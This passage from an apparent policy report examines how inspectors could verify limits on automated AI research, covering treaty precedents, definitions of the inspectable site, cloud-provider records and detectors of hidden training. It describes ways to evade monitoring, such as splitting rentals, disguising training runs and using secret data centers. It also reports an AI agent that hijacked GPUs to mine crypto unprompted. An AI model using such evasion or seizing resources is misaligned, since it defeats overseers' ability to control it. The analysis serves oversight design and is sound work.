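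The countries with the most advanced nuclear programs accepted less than the IAEA's Model Additional Protocol requires of others. The IAEA let each nuclear-weapon state choose which measures it would apply. The UK, for example, agreed to declare its research only where the work was done for or with a state without nuclear weapons, or was otherwise relevant to one. This part of the nuclear precedent is not encouraging for an agreement on AI research, which would need its strongest declarations from the United States and China because they have the leading labs.

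### Missiles that had to stay on a list

The United States and the Soviet Union listed the places where missiles were allowed and banned them everywhere else.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. This took up to three years, and each side needed to keep track of the other's remaining missiles during that time. Article VIII (Reagan Library, 1987) limited missiles with ranges above 1,000 kilometers to deployment areas and support facilities on an agreed list, except while they were in transit. Neither side could add to the list or change a boundary, except for the places where missiles were destroyed. A transit could last no more than 25 days. The owner had to report it within 48 hours of its end and include at least one location for every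 four days of the trip.

Listing the permitted sites made violations much easier to recognize. If a satellite photographed a missile covered by the treaty at an unlisted base, its presence there was a violation, whatever its purpose. Inspectors could concentrate on the listed sites. They had the right to 20 short-notice visits a year at first and fewer later, for a total of 185 over 13 years.

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors also watched one factory in each country continuously. *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander 2012) describes how thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah in June 1988 to guard the gates of the Hercules plant, which manufactured Pershing II missiles. They inspected every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile. The Americans chose to monitor a missile factory at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains. This method works only if the forbidden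 object needs a long vehicle. The treaty also exempted certain research and development launch sites from inspection, so it is a weak model for checking research.

START I, which the two countries signed in 1991 to reduce their long-range nuclear weapons, extended the list approach. The US State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions* defines a facility as any of 19 kinds of place, from a submarine base to a site where old missiles are on display.

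Some of these definitions contain the word "specified". According to FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, an American commentary, a place under such a definition counts only if its owner declares it. If the definition omits the word, every place that fits the description counts, and the owner has to declare it. The definition of missile production facilities omits it, so neither country could exempt a factory by leaving it off the list. An AI treaty that covered "specified" data centers would let State A or State B choose which ones to open to inspection. Without that word, P's region would come under the treaty as soon as it did the kind of work the treaty described.

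START I also covered road-mobile missile launchers. Each side could move them routinely within deployment areas of up to 125,000 square kilometers, almost the size of England. A deployment area resembles a cloud region in that the other side knew the area and the number of launchers in it, but not where each one was at a given moment. Unlike a launcher, however, an AI agent can move to another continent in a few minutes.

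At a START site, inspectors confirmed the number of declared items and checked that there were no others. Under the US State Department's *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects*, they were to use agreed size criteria, so they did not have to search every small space. A size rule would also work for servers, but not for model checkpoints, because a few small drives can hold a trillion parameters.

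The START negotiators cared a great deal about telemetry, the performance measurements that a missile broadcasts during a test flight and that the other side can record and study. As FAS explains, the treaty banned each side, with limited exceptions, from encrypting its telemetry or from recording it on board and recovering it later instead of broadcasting it. The negotiators did not define a site where this data had to be. A similar duty for AI might require a lab to keep certain logs readable to inspectors wherever it stored them.

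*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a published draft treaty, applies the list approach to AI chips. Each state would gather its chips in monitored data centers, and other states would check that it had done so. The draft's commentary says this should be straightforward for large data centers, since intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that a data center would be hard to find with some detection methods if it were underwater or had very good operational security. If the plan worked, State B would have L's 20,000 chips on a list, and a chip found anywhere else would be a violation, but inspectors would still have to find out what the listed chips were doing.

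The missile treaties are no longer in force. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, and New START, the last treaty in the START series, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, note that the United States and Russia have no agreed cap on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades. Even a precise list of sites is useful only while both governments want to keep the agreement.

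### An area to search

Inspectors can go to the address of a factory or missile base, but they may not know exactly where a secret nuclear explosion took place. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, relies on a worldwide network of sensors to detect an explosion and estimate its location. The estimate may be off by several kilometers, so inspectors would have to search an area.

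The treaty text published by the CTBTO (2023), the organization responsible for the test ban, limits the inspection area to 1,000 square kilometers. The area must be continuous, and no two points in it may be more than 50 kilometers apart. A circle of the maximum size would be about 36 kilometers across. FAS's *On-Site Inspections*, an American commentary on the treaty, explains that these limits rule out a single inspection of separate areas, as well as odd shapes such as a strip one kilometer wide and a thousand kilometers long. The area can extend across a border.

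Inspectors would need separate inspections for L's offices and the chips unless the offices were near the border with State B. The rule would be more useful within State B. If inspectors knew that L used P's region but not which of its five buildings, one search area could cover all five, provided the buildings were close together.

In a cloud region, however, the main uncertainty is rarely geographic. The inspectors may know the exact building but not which of its 2,500 servers ran the experiment, or which of P's customers ordered it. Searching a smaller area would not help, so they would have to use P's records to narrow the search by customer account and time.

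An inspection under the test-ban treaty can last 60 days, with an extension of up to 70 more. This time is useful because an underground explosion leaves aftershocks, disturbed ground and radioactive gases that may seep out for weeks. But before inspectors started work, L could erase the encryption key to an experiment it wanted to hide.

### What still works for chips and data

These treaties define sites on the assumption that inspectors are looking for something physical, or for the traces it leaves. The table compares the treaties' assumptions with the two main things an AI inspector would look for.

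| Assumption | Where a treaty uses it | Chips | Checkpoints, code and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object stays in a known place | The perimeter around a chemical plant | Mostly true | False |
| It moves slowly | The INF limit of 25 days in transit | True: emptying L's hall takes over five days | False: a 14 TB checkpoint can leave in 19 minutes |
| It is in one place at a time | Counts of missiles at START sites | True | False: the original remains after copying |
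| Its use leaves physical traces | Samples at nuclear and chemical sites | Partly true: power use shows activity, not its purpose | Mostly false: other records are the main trace |

The methods of earlier treaties still work quite well for locating chips. States can list the data halls, ban large numbers of chips elsewhere, draw a perimeter and compare serial numbers with the declaration. These methods fail when inspectors need to find out what the chips are doing.

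Under the INF Treaty, crews destroyed a ground-launched cruise missile by cutting its airframe lengthwise into two pieces, and inspectors could watch and subtract one from the total. Even this kind of counting does not work for data, because Lab L could delete a checkpoint in front of inspectors without proving that no copy remained in State C.

The IAEA's requirement that states declare research they control and START's ban on encrypting telemetry do not depend on where the data is. Under START, each side could receive the other's telemetry broadcasts directly, but L's experiment logs would come from L, so inspectors would have to check them against P's records.

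## Which definition of the site would fit AI research?

An agreement on AI research could define the inspectable site as a building, as a company, as everything a lab controls, or as one research project and all the machines it used. Researchers have worked out the first two definitions in some detail. The other two appear only as fragments of larger proposals, so any account of how they would affect a lab like L is mostly inference.

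### The building

The most complete text built around places is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. It would halt work toward AI systems far more capable than people, perhaps for decades, which goes well beyond pacing automated research. The United States and China would form its first executive council, and a technical body under them would coordinate the inspections.

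The draft applies to any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, or with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state would have 120 days to gather such clusters into declared facilities and file a register of the chips' locations, types, serial numbers and connections. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors could install cameras in the declared facilities, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some jobs to check that the operator had described them correctly. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

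Some of these methods are still being tested. Amodo reports that Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted racks of H100 servers with monitoring equipment so that a government-funded team can try to defeat it.

The limit of 16 is based on how long training would take. The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requires monitoring of those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Under fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. A group with a few undeclared chips could therefore train small models, but training a forbidden one would be impractical.

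Research often needs much less computing. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cataloged 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much computing each took. A cap of eight H100s would have allowed about half of them. The inventors of the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, trained all their models on one machine less than a tenth as fast as a single H100.

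These figures probably understate what a lab needs today. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts, much of the later testing at scale and everything the closed labs keep secret. The amount of hardware used to develop such innovations also roughly doubled each year, and if that trend continues, the median would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028. But an agreement with a threshold of 16 chips would still leave a good deal of useful research outside the site.

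The draft treats rented capacity mainly as a question of where the chips are. Governments need not take ownership of the chips, and a large data center can stay where it is. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The text hardly mentions tenants. The register lists chips rather than customers, and the operator declares what the chips are doing. In Lab L's case the operator would be P, which does not know what the experiments are for. Even companies from states outside the agreement could rent chips inside it if inspectors monitored the use, although the commentary allows for a ban.

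Foreign hosts have most of the duties, because each state answers for the chips in its own jurisdiction. State B would have to declare the 20,000 chips that L uses. A separate article forbids members from assisting prohibited research, including by hosting it or providing chips. The commentary gives an example similar to Lab L's case, in which a company in one jurisdiction hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three states would be responsible for its own part, and the technical body would have to work out from their separate reports that they described the same experiment.

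The MIRI draft adds challenge inspections for suspected sites. The council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. The state where the site stands must then grant access within 24 hours. Officials may search people and vehicles leaving during that time, but the draft does not mention data leaving over the network.

The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year on any member's territory. A visit to P's hall would count toward State B's 20, even if the suspicion concerned a State A lab. Both the requesting state and "the Party being inspected" must approve the inspectors, and it is unclear from the text whether the inspected party would be State A or State B.

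MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart had earlier argued against starting from buildings. Their *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onward. Twenty data centers with 5,000 H100s each could cooperate on one large training run, and each would draw only about six megawatts, little enough for a government to hide fairly easily. A rule about data centers would also send inspectors to many that have no AI chips, since more than 80% of data center power in 2024 went to non-AI work.

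They also describe a way to check known chips, called compute accounting. The owner keeps a register of every job, and inspectors verify enough of it to show that the remaining chip-hours could not contain a violation. L's 20,000 chips provide 14.4 million chip-hours in 30 days. The experiment that L's agent launched at night used 8,000 chips for six hours, or 48,000 chip-hours. Even if inspectors accounted for 97% of the month's chip-hours, the other 3% could contain nine such experiments, or 9,000 six-hour tests on eight chips each. Compute accounting is therefore much better at ruling out a huge training run than at ruling out forbidden research.

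### The company

Whole-lab inspection starts with the organization. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier labs, with physical access and read-only access to internal communications, work logs, code repositories and compute telemetry (measurements of what the chips are doing). AI Frontiers compares this to a chief information security officer's view of a company, without the power to change anything.

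The argument that inspections could verify a ban on autonomous AI research relies on the job and experiment logs that labs already keep. Most labs also record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data, according to AI Frontiers. Inspectors could start with the largest jobs, question the staff involved, and use AI systems to search the remaining records for anything suspicious. To hide a large project, a lab would have to keep its code, messages, job history and employees' answers consistent. A second, secret lab would need chips, which manufacturers' records could reveal.

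This is a strong argument about an experiment's purpose, which inspectors cannot see in a data hall. In State A, they could read the transcript of L's agent to find its reason for the experiment and check whether any person had approved it.

The AI search is a weaker part of the plan, particularly where inspectors would rely on the lab's own agents, which might themselves be under suspicion. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that an AI reviewer would have to resist manipulation and not sabotage the inspection. Outsiders would also need proof that every required review took place.

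AI Frontiers' conclusion depends on physical access to "frontier labs and datacenters", as if a government that could open one could also open the other. This is roughly true of Google DeepMind, whose parent company runs its own data centers, but not of Lab L, which rents machines from P. L can show inspectors its account with P, its bills and the measurements it takes from inside those machines. It can't take the inspectors into P's hall, because cloud customers generally have no right to enter the hall themselves. At the Monarch campus, inspectors with full access to Anthropic's offices would still need Nscale to let them in.

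Inspectors working only inside L also could not tell whether a related company had rented more chips from P under another name. P might know, and so might a rival cloud provider that L had never mentioned.

A government could order providers on its own territory to cooperate, but the AI Frontiers plan includes no role for a third country. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that remotely used about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. American inspectors in Shanghai might have watched the company's engineers submit the computing jobs, but China could not have admitted the inspectors to the data center in Indonesia.

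Whole-lab inspection also exposes much that is unrelated to research, such as customers' conversations and personnel files. AI Frontiers replies that rival states can already steal most of a lab's secrets. That may be true of training methods, but it would do little to reassure a hospital or bank that uses the lab's models.

### Control

The site could instead be everything the lab's accounts and keys can reach, wherever it is. No published AI agreement defines a site this way. The European Commission took a similar approach when it demanded staff emails that Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, kept on servers in China.

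Inspectors could map such a site in four steps:

1. List every account that L's employees, programs and agents use, and every master key in its key service.
2. List everything that those accounts and keys can open, start, change or delete.
3. Search there for further accounts and keys, such as a password saved in a program, and add them to the list.
4. Repeat until nothing new turns up.

Under this definition, an inspection that started at L's offices in State A would extend to the jobs in P's region and the stored copies in State C, even if nobody at L knew the buildings' addresses. It would not extend to P's other customers, because L's keys do not open their files.

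But taken literally, the definition covers too much. L's engineers can log in to public code libraries, suppliers' ordering systems and perhaps their customers' computers. When OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's production systems with stolen credentials, this definition would have made those systems part of OpenAI's inspectable site. A better test is whether L has the authority to decide what happens to something, such as whether to run, copy or delete it. A separate duty to report break-ins would then have to cover cases like the one at Hugging Face.

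L could also shrink the site at any time by closing an account or giving a key to another company. The definition therefore needs a look-back period, so that it covers anything L controlled during, say, the previous 12 months. This would work only if P and the key service kept their own records of closed accounts and deleted keys for that long.

Two gaps would remain. No account gives access to an unplugged disk, such as the 60 drives that the Chinese engineers took to Malaysia in suitcases. A contractor could also run experiments using its own account and send L only a page of results.

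### The project

Under a project definition, inspectors would choose one research program and follow it through every machine it used. The closest published material is in Scher's catalog of 28 ways to verify research restrictions. Scher separates research that an agreement would ban from research it would allow under monitoring. A lab would register its plans for monitored research in advance, keep records of meetings, code changes and computing jobs, and hand over selected records when inspectors asked. An AI system could also read the lab's code and report only what mattered for compliance, keeping the rest private.

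Suppose L had to give each registered project a number, and its software attached that number to every job and file. Inspectors interested in project 417 could find the agent's transcript in State A, the job on 8,000 chips in State B, and the checkpoint and its copy in State C. They would have no reason to open L's payroll or read its customers' conversations. A company with valuable secrets would probably find this the easiest of the four definitions to accept.

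It also depends most on the company's honesty. L could leave a forbidden experiment unregistered or attach it to a harmless project. Scher expects registration mainly to prevent accidental violations and remove excuses for deliberate ones, since a lab caught doing unregistered research could hardly claim to have misunderstood the rules. Scher also concedes that it is hard to predict where research will lead.

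Research agents make this harder. An agent that sets out to reduce a model's memory use may find a better training method and test it ten times before anyone at L arrives at work. A person would then have to decide whether that work was still part of project 417. Projects in one lab also share code, data and earlier checkpoints, so an inspector who followed every connection could end up examining most of the company.

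### The four definitions applied to Lab L

| Definition | What it catches | What it misses | What it over-collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | The 20,000 chips in State B, their power use and the jobs P declares | The agent and keys in State A, the copy in State C, and small clusters elsewhere | The work of P's other customers in the same halls |
| Company | L's staff, code, transcripts and logs | P's own records, the physical chips, and work by affiliates or contractors | Customers' data, personnel files and unrelated products |
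| Control | The agent, the keys, the jobs in State B and the copy in State C | Unplugged disks, contractors' accounts, and anything L gave up before the look-back period | Systems that L can use but does not run, unless the test requires authority over them |
| Project | The agent's decision, the job on 8,000 chips, the checkpoint and its copy | Unregistered or mislabeled research | Code and data that other projects share |

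Only the building definition gives inspectors evidence from outside L without further rules. Under the other three, inspectors can learn why the experiment took place, but they would start from L's own records and need P's records to check them.

### Affiliates, contractors and small rentals

To escape all four definitions, a lab could divide the work. It might set up a subsidiary under a different name, pay a contractor to run experiments, or rent 16 chips from each of 500 small providers. The last method would give Lab L 8,000 chips without exceeding the MIRI draft's limit at any one address.

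The draft addresses part of this problem by counting chips in different places as one cluster if links faster than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if a network lets them work on a job together. It also bars states from breaking up clusters or rotating chips among sites to avoid monitoring. These rules would cover a single training run spread over the 500 rentals.

They might not catch 1,000 separate experiments on eight chips each. These experiments need to send their scores to the agent that planned them, but they don't need to exchange data with one another. If the 500 providers had never owned more than 16 chips each, nobody would have broken up a cluster either.

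The usual reply is to add up what each customer uses. US banks do this with cash. They must report transactions above $10,000, and they count several made for the same person on one day as one. Splitting a payment to avoid the report is a crime called structuring, and Scher and Thiergart note that earlier researchers adapted the term to AI as "structured training". Cloud providers could report rentals to a common register, which would total them by customer. L's total would have to include its subsidiaries and any contractor whose research it paid for or whose results it received.

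The usefulness of such a register depends on the names in it. The Malaysian data center's tenant was a local company with three Malaysian directors, so a simple total would have counted it as a separate customer. Reporting every eight-chip rental would also burden universities and small firms with no connection to a frontier lab.

An agreement could avoid much of that burden by placing the duty on the labs. L would have to declare all the computing it used for research, however little, including what its affiliates and contractors rented for it. Scher suggests that five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that the company is doing no forbidden research, and such statements could support this rule. US law already makes executives personally certify their companies' financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. Scher thinks the employees'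 statements would be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

Inspectors would get another chance when L tried to use what it had learned. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so L would eventually want to test a promising method on thousands of chips. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored clusters for new methods. If L's next run in State B used a method that no registered project had produced, inspectors could ask where it came from. By then the research would be finished, but L would have trouble benefiting fully from it without being noticed.

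This check fails if L has a secret data center large enough for the final training run, and Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem. Reporting and aggregation rules should work fairly well on an established company whose employees mostly obey the law, but they would do much less against a government that set up the affiliates itself.

### Research only in declared facilities

An agreement could require restricted research to run only in declared facilities, much as the INF Treaty kept missiles at listed bases. Inspectors could then install their equipment in a few places and leave it there, instead of following research wherever it goes. If the states chose those places well, they would also have fewer foreign hosts to deal with.

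But research at an unlisted data center is harder to recognize than a missile at an unlisted base, because someone would have to show that L's job there was restricted research and not ordinary work for a customer. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by requiring every cluster above its limit to be in a declared facility, whatever the chips are used for.

The narrower rule is particularly hard to apply to research agents, because an agent planning an experiment uses chips in the same way as a model answering customers. The MIRI commentary acknowledges that verifying that nobody is creating a new model is much easier than verifying that existing models are not doing forbidden research. To be sure that L's agents worked only in declared facilities, inspectors would have to check what models were doing everywhere else.

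Either version would be costly. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the largest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2% of US GDP. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Letting large data centers stay where they are, as MIRI proposes, would avoid most of the cost of moving them. Covering the remaining clusters, outside the United States, would still require the cooperation of host states.

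Labs would also lose flexibility. P now gives L whichever 8,000 chips are available, in any facility. Under the new rule, L would have to reserve 8,000 in a declared facility. If L used them for only six hours a day, it would waste three-quarters of their capacity. P could rent them to other customers the rest of the time, but the inspectors' equipment would then monitor those customers too.

The loss of privacy grows with the number of chips monitored. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a plan in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan would let governments read almost everything that people and businesses ask AI systems to do. The plan would allow only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide to serve consumers with a full guarantee that nobody stores their requests, compared with up to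 100 billion without that guarantee.

The critique also objects that the plan would let the United States and China destroy each other's computing capacity without a procedure for settling disputes first. MIRI considers it an advantage that gathered chips are easier to disable, because this could deter a state from breaking the agreement. A government whose economy depended on those chips might not consider this an advantage.

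In a reply published with the critique, the plan's developers write that the plan would still work if a much larger share of requests were not stored. They also think that transparency and mutual deterrence would be better than the present situation, even if governments had to settle each dispute as it arose. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the United States could carry out such a plan, because its government is much less able than China's to direct companies and infrastructure quickly.

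Moving every cluster of more than 16 chips seems disproportionate for an agreement that only paces automated research. A more modest rule would require declared labs to run their largest experiments in declared facilities and let them run smaller ones elsewhere if they reported them. Inspectors could then examine the jobs that matter most at fixed sites, and most other cloud customers would notice no change.

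### A combined definition

No published proposal contains the following definition. It is a new construction that uses each of the four ideas for the job it does best:

> The inspectable site of a declared lab consists of everything that the lab, its affiliates and its contractors use for AI research and either control now or controlled at any time in the previous 12 months. It includes the machines that did the work and their operators' records of it, whoever owns them.

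The company idea determines who must answer to inspectors. L answers for itself, its subsidiaries and any contractor whose research it funds or whose results it receives.

How far the duty extends depends on control. L must produce the copy in State C because L has the authority to open, move and delete it. The 12-month period is a compromise, since a longer one would catch more but require P to keep more records.

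Defining the site by project limits what inspectors may read. They can open the code, transcripts and checkpoints of a research program, but not L's customer conversations or personnel files. But L cannot set this limit alone. If P's records include a job that matches no registered project or declared customer service, inspectors may treat it as research until L shows otherwise.

Defining the site as a building gives inspectors a place to enter. They may go into any hall where L used more than 16 H100-equivalents during the period, count the chips and compare P's records with the machines. They may not examine the work of P's other customers. This threshold applies only to entry, and L must report even an experiment on a single chip.

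In the example, P's records would show 48,000 chip-hours on L's account. If L had registered the experiment, inspectors would compare the registration with the agent's transcript and the checkpoint. Otherwise, L would have to explain the job or open its code to inspectors.

A hostile state could abuse the rule on unmatched jobs by demanding explanations for thousands of tiny experiments. To limit this, inspectors could examine every large job and only a random sample of the small ones. Suppose L ran 9,000 small experiments in a month and inspectors examined 300. If 90 were forbidden, the inspectors would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one. If only five were forbidden, the chance would fall to about 16%. Both figures assume that inspectors recognize any forbidden experiment they examine, which will be hard until governments agree on what counts as restricted research.

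The definition covers only labs that a state has declared, so finding undeclared ones would still depend on chip records, intelligence and whistleblowers. It also creates duties for P, which may never have signed anything. State A can bind Lab L, but P's machines are in State B, and P may have promised its customers to keep their records confidential.

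## What can a cloud provider see and hand over?

A cloud provider knows a lot about its customers' work without reading any of it, because it has to bill them, keep the machines running and detect fraud. P could tell inspectors that Lab L's account used 8,000 chips in State B for six hours one night, but not what the experiment was for or whether a person had asked for it.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, worked out how governments might use such knowledge. They compared cloud providers to banks, which keep records, identify their customers and look into suspicious payments. A provider would have similar roles:

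- As a record keeper, it would store high-level data on who used how much computing power.
- As a verifier, it would check customers' identities and compare their descriptions of their jobs with its own measurements.
- As an enforcer, it would restrict or cut off customers who broke the rules.

Heim and colleagues also ask providers to protect models from theft. Their main example was a US executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but the order ended in January 2025. They expected that many countries would have to take part in any such scheme, since AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight.

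### What the provider records

Heim and colleagues read providers' privacy policies and held six interviews with large and small providers. They concluded that providers already collected most of the data this kind of oversight would need. The table shows what P might hold about L's experiment.

| P's record | What it would show | How L could mislead P |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | L's name, billing address and bank details | Rent through another company |
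| Chips, hours and region | 8,000 chips in State B for six hours | Very difficult |
| Power use, and traffic between machines | That the chips worked together on one job | Change the job's pattern, probably at a cost in speed |
| Readings from each chip | Whether the job looked like training | Change the job's pattern, probably at a cost in speed |
| Storage and outgoing traffic | That L saved a large file and a copy left for State C | Add unrelated files and traffic |
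| Access logs | Which login requested the chips, and when | Let people and agents share a login |

The billing records are the most reliable, and they set an upper limit on the size of the job. If the chips are H100s, each can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so 8,000 of them could do at most 1.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in six hours. Chips rarely reach full speed, and at 34%, the figure Heim and colleagues use, the total would be about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Inspectors enforcing the MIRI draft would know from the bill alone that the job was too small to break the ban at 10<sup>24</sup> operations but probably large enough to need monitoring.

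Identity records are much weaker, as the Malaysian case showed. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers do what banks do with risky customers and find out who ultimately owns the company that opened the account. Very few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model, so a provider could investigate each of them, though it could not investigate everyone who rents eight chips.

### What it normally cannot see

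Cloud providers design their systems to avoid inspecting customers' code, data, prompts or models. Their terms of service generally allow them access only with the customer's permission, to keep the system working, or when legally compelled. A provider therefore would not know which model a customer was training, what data it used or how well the trained model performed.

P also would not know whether a person or an agent had started the job. The access log records a login and a time, but an agent may use an engineer's login, and an engineer may use a login that L created for its software.

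The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* describes an incident at a research project linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, in which firewall alerts flagged traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. They found the cause only when they compared the times of the alerts with their own training records and saw that the traffic coincided with periods when an AI agent was running code by itself. Nobody had prompted the agent to mine, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). Someone who had only the firewall's records could not have told whether the agent or an intruder was responsible.

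### How a tenant can reduce what the provider sees

The billing record reveals so much about Lab L because L rents chips by the job. Suppose L instead rented all 20,000 chips for a year and assigned jobs to them with its own software, as Anthropic does across its providers. P's bill would then show a single rental of 175 million chip-hours but not the six-hour experiment. P might still notice 8,000 chips speeding up and slowing down together. If L rented the whole building and ran the monitoring software too, P might see only the site's total power use and the traffic on the cables leaving it.

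An agreement could partly fix this by requiring L's software to send P a copy of each job entry when the job starts. L could still write a false entry, but it could not change the entry after learning that inspectors were coming.

If L keeps its own encryption keys, P can hand over L's files only in unreadable form, but it can still record the time of each request that a job sends to L's key service. P could also in principle copy readable data from a running machine's memory, although this would normally break its contract with L.

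Confidential computing is meant to prevent such copying. It is a set of hardware features that keep a job's data hidden even from the machine's owner, and it typically works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip and vouches for it.
2. When a job starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with its key.
3. L's key service checks the signature and the fingerprint, and releases the data key only if both are correct.
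4. The machine decrypts the data inside a protected area that P's software cannot read.

P could still measure hours, power and traffic. The signed fingerprint might even help inspectors, since L could use it to prove that an approved program had run while keeping the program's data private. This would work well for a finished model that answers customers for months, but less well for research agents, which may write a new program for every experiment, each with a fingerprint that nobody has approved.

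The hardware may also be too insecure for an agreement between rival states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in Intel and AMD security hardware in 2024. Manufacturers often cannot repair such flaws in chips they have already sold. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Telling training from inference

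Some proposed rules would let a lab run its finished models (inference) but not train new ones. A provider can try to tell the two apart without reading any data, because training takes more computation. In inference, a model only processes its input. In training, it also works backward to find out how to change each parameter, which takes about twice as much computation as processing the input, and the chips then update the parameters.

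Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that it would probably be difficult to tell what a chip was doing from measurements such as power use if a government was trying to hide it, but three studies from 2026 are more encouraging.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that recognizes training from nine readings Nvidia chips already produce, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, and the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. Over five rounds, they then invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to catch them. It averaged 95.2% against unfamiliar disguises, but caught only 43% to 87% of training runs when the disguise was designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Disguised training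 on several chips at once was easier to catch, at 99.6% or better, though no test used more than eight chips.

Storing these readings would take little space. At four bytes per reading, L's 20,000 chips would produce about 23 TB a year, less than a third of the data that the Chinese engineers carried to Malaysia. False alarms would be a bigger problem. The classifier mistook other work for training about 3% of the time, so 10,000 half-minute samples of ordinary customers' work would produce about 300 false alarms. P would have to combine many samples before reporting anyone.

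The provider's software collects these readings, so the provider can alter them but a tenant normally cannot. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this weakness by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested each disguise on a detector trained with examples of the other three. The detector caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, or at least 98% after they added a rule aimed at it. Inspectors would need access to the chips to install such probes, and nobody yet knows how well the method works on other chip models.

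One meter for a whole data center would be much easier to install and would still pick up the regular rhythm of a large training run, whose chips pause together about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. It caught at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small tests, a trainer using the disguise needed 93% to 267% more computing to get an equally good model.

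These results come from simulated power data, so data from a real building may be harder to interpret. The detector also responds to a rhythm in power use, so work other than training would set it off if it had a similar cycle.

Training and inference may also become harder to tell apart as they grow more alike, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable basis for rules. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces many answers, and the training program then adjusts the model according to how good they were. The chips may spend most of such a run generating answers, which looks like inference.

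### What the records show about automated research

Inspectors could not identify automated research with a training detector alone, even a perfect one, because automated research and ordinary business both involve training and inference. Scher expects that most realistic definitions of restricted research would be hard to enforce by classifying what chips are doing. Existing law offers little help, because the computing thresholds reviewed in *Beyond Training* (2026) all apply to training, and none creates a duty for inference.

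Small experiments are particularly easy to miss. The data center that Kimpson and colleagues simulated always ran eight small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background, which together used a tenth of its computing power, and the detector learned to treat them as normal. A tenth of L's chips is 2,000, enough to run 250 eight-chip experiments at once.

Provider records are more useful for noticing a change in the overall pattern. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how a lab divides its computing among training, experiments, customers and internal inference. If internal inference grew much faster than customer use, agents might be doing more of the research. The growth could also have other causes, such as a change in the market, a more efficient model or staff using the company's chatbot more.

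P might not be able to tell the two kinds of inference apart. Customers' requests often go first to a lab's own servers, which pass them on to the chips. If L's agents sent their requests through the same servers, P would see only traffic from L.

The timing of jobs is weak evidence of who directed them. If an experiment starts at 3 a.m., four seconds after the last one ended, software almost certainly launched it. But researchers have long used scripts to run experiments they planned themselves. An agent, unlike a script, chooses the next experiment, and the evidence of that choice is in L's transcripts.

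The more direct measures that Chan and colleagues propose also come from inside the lab. They include how researchers spend their time, how much AI contributes to major decisions, and which actions AI systems may take without approval. A company that feared government intervention might understate all of these, and P's records would provide a check. If L declared that its agents used 500 chips, but P found 5,000 running inference with little customer traffic, inspectors would have good reason to ask for the transcripts.

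### Providers with a stake in the lab

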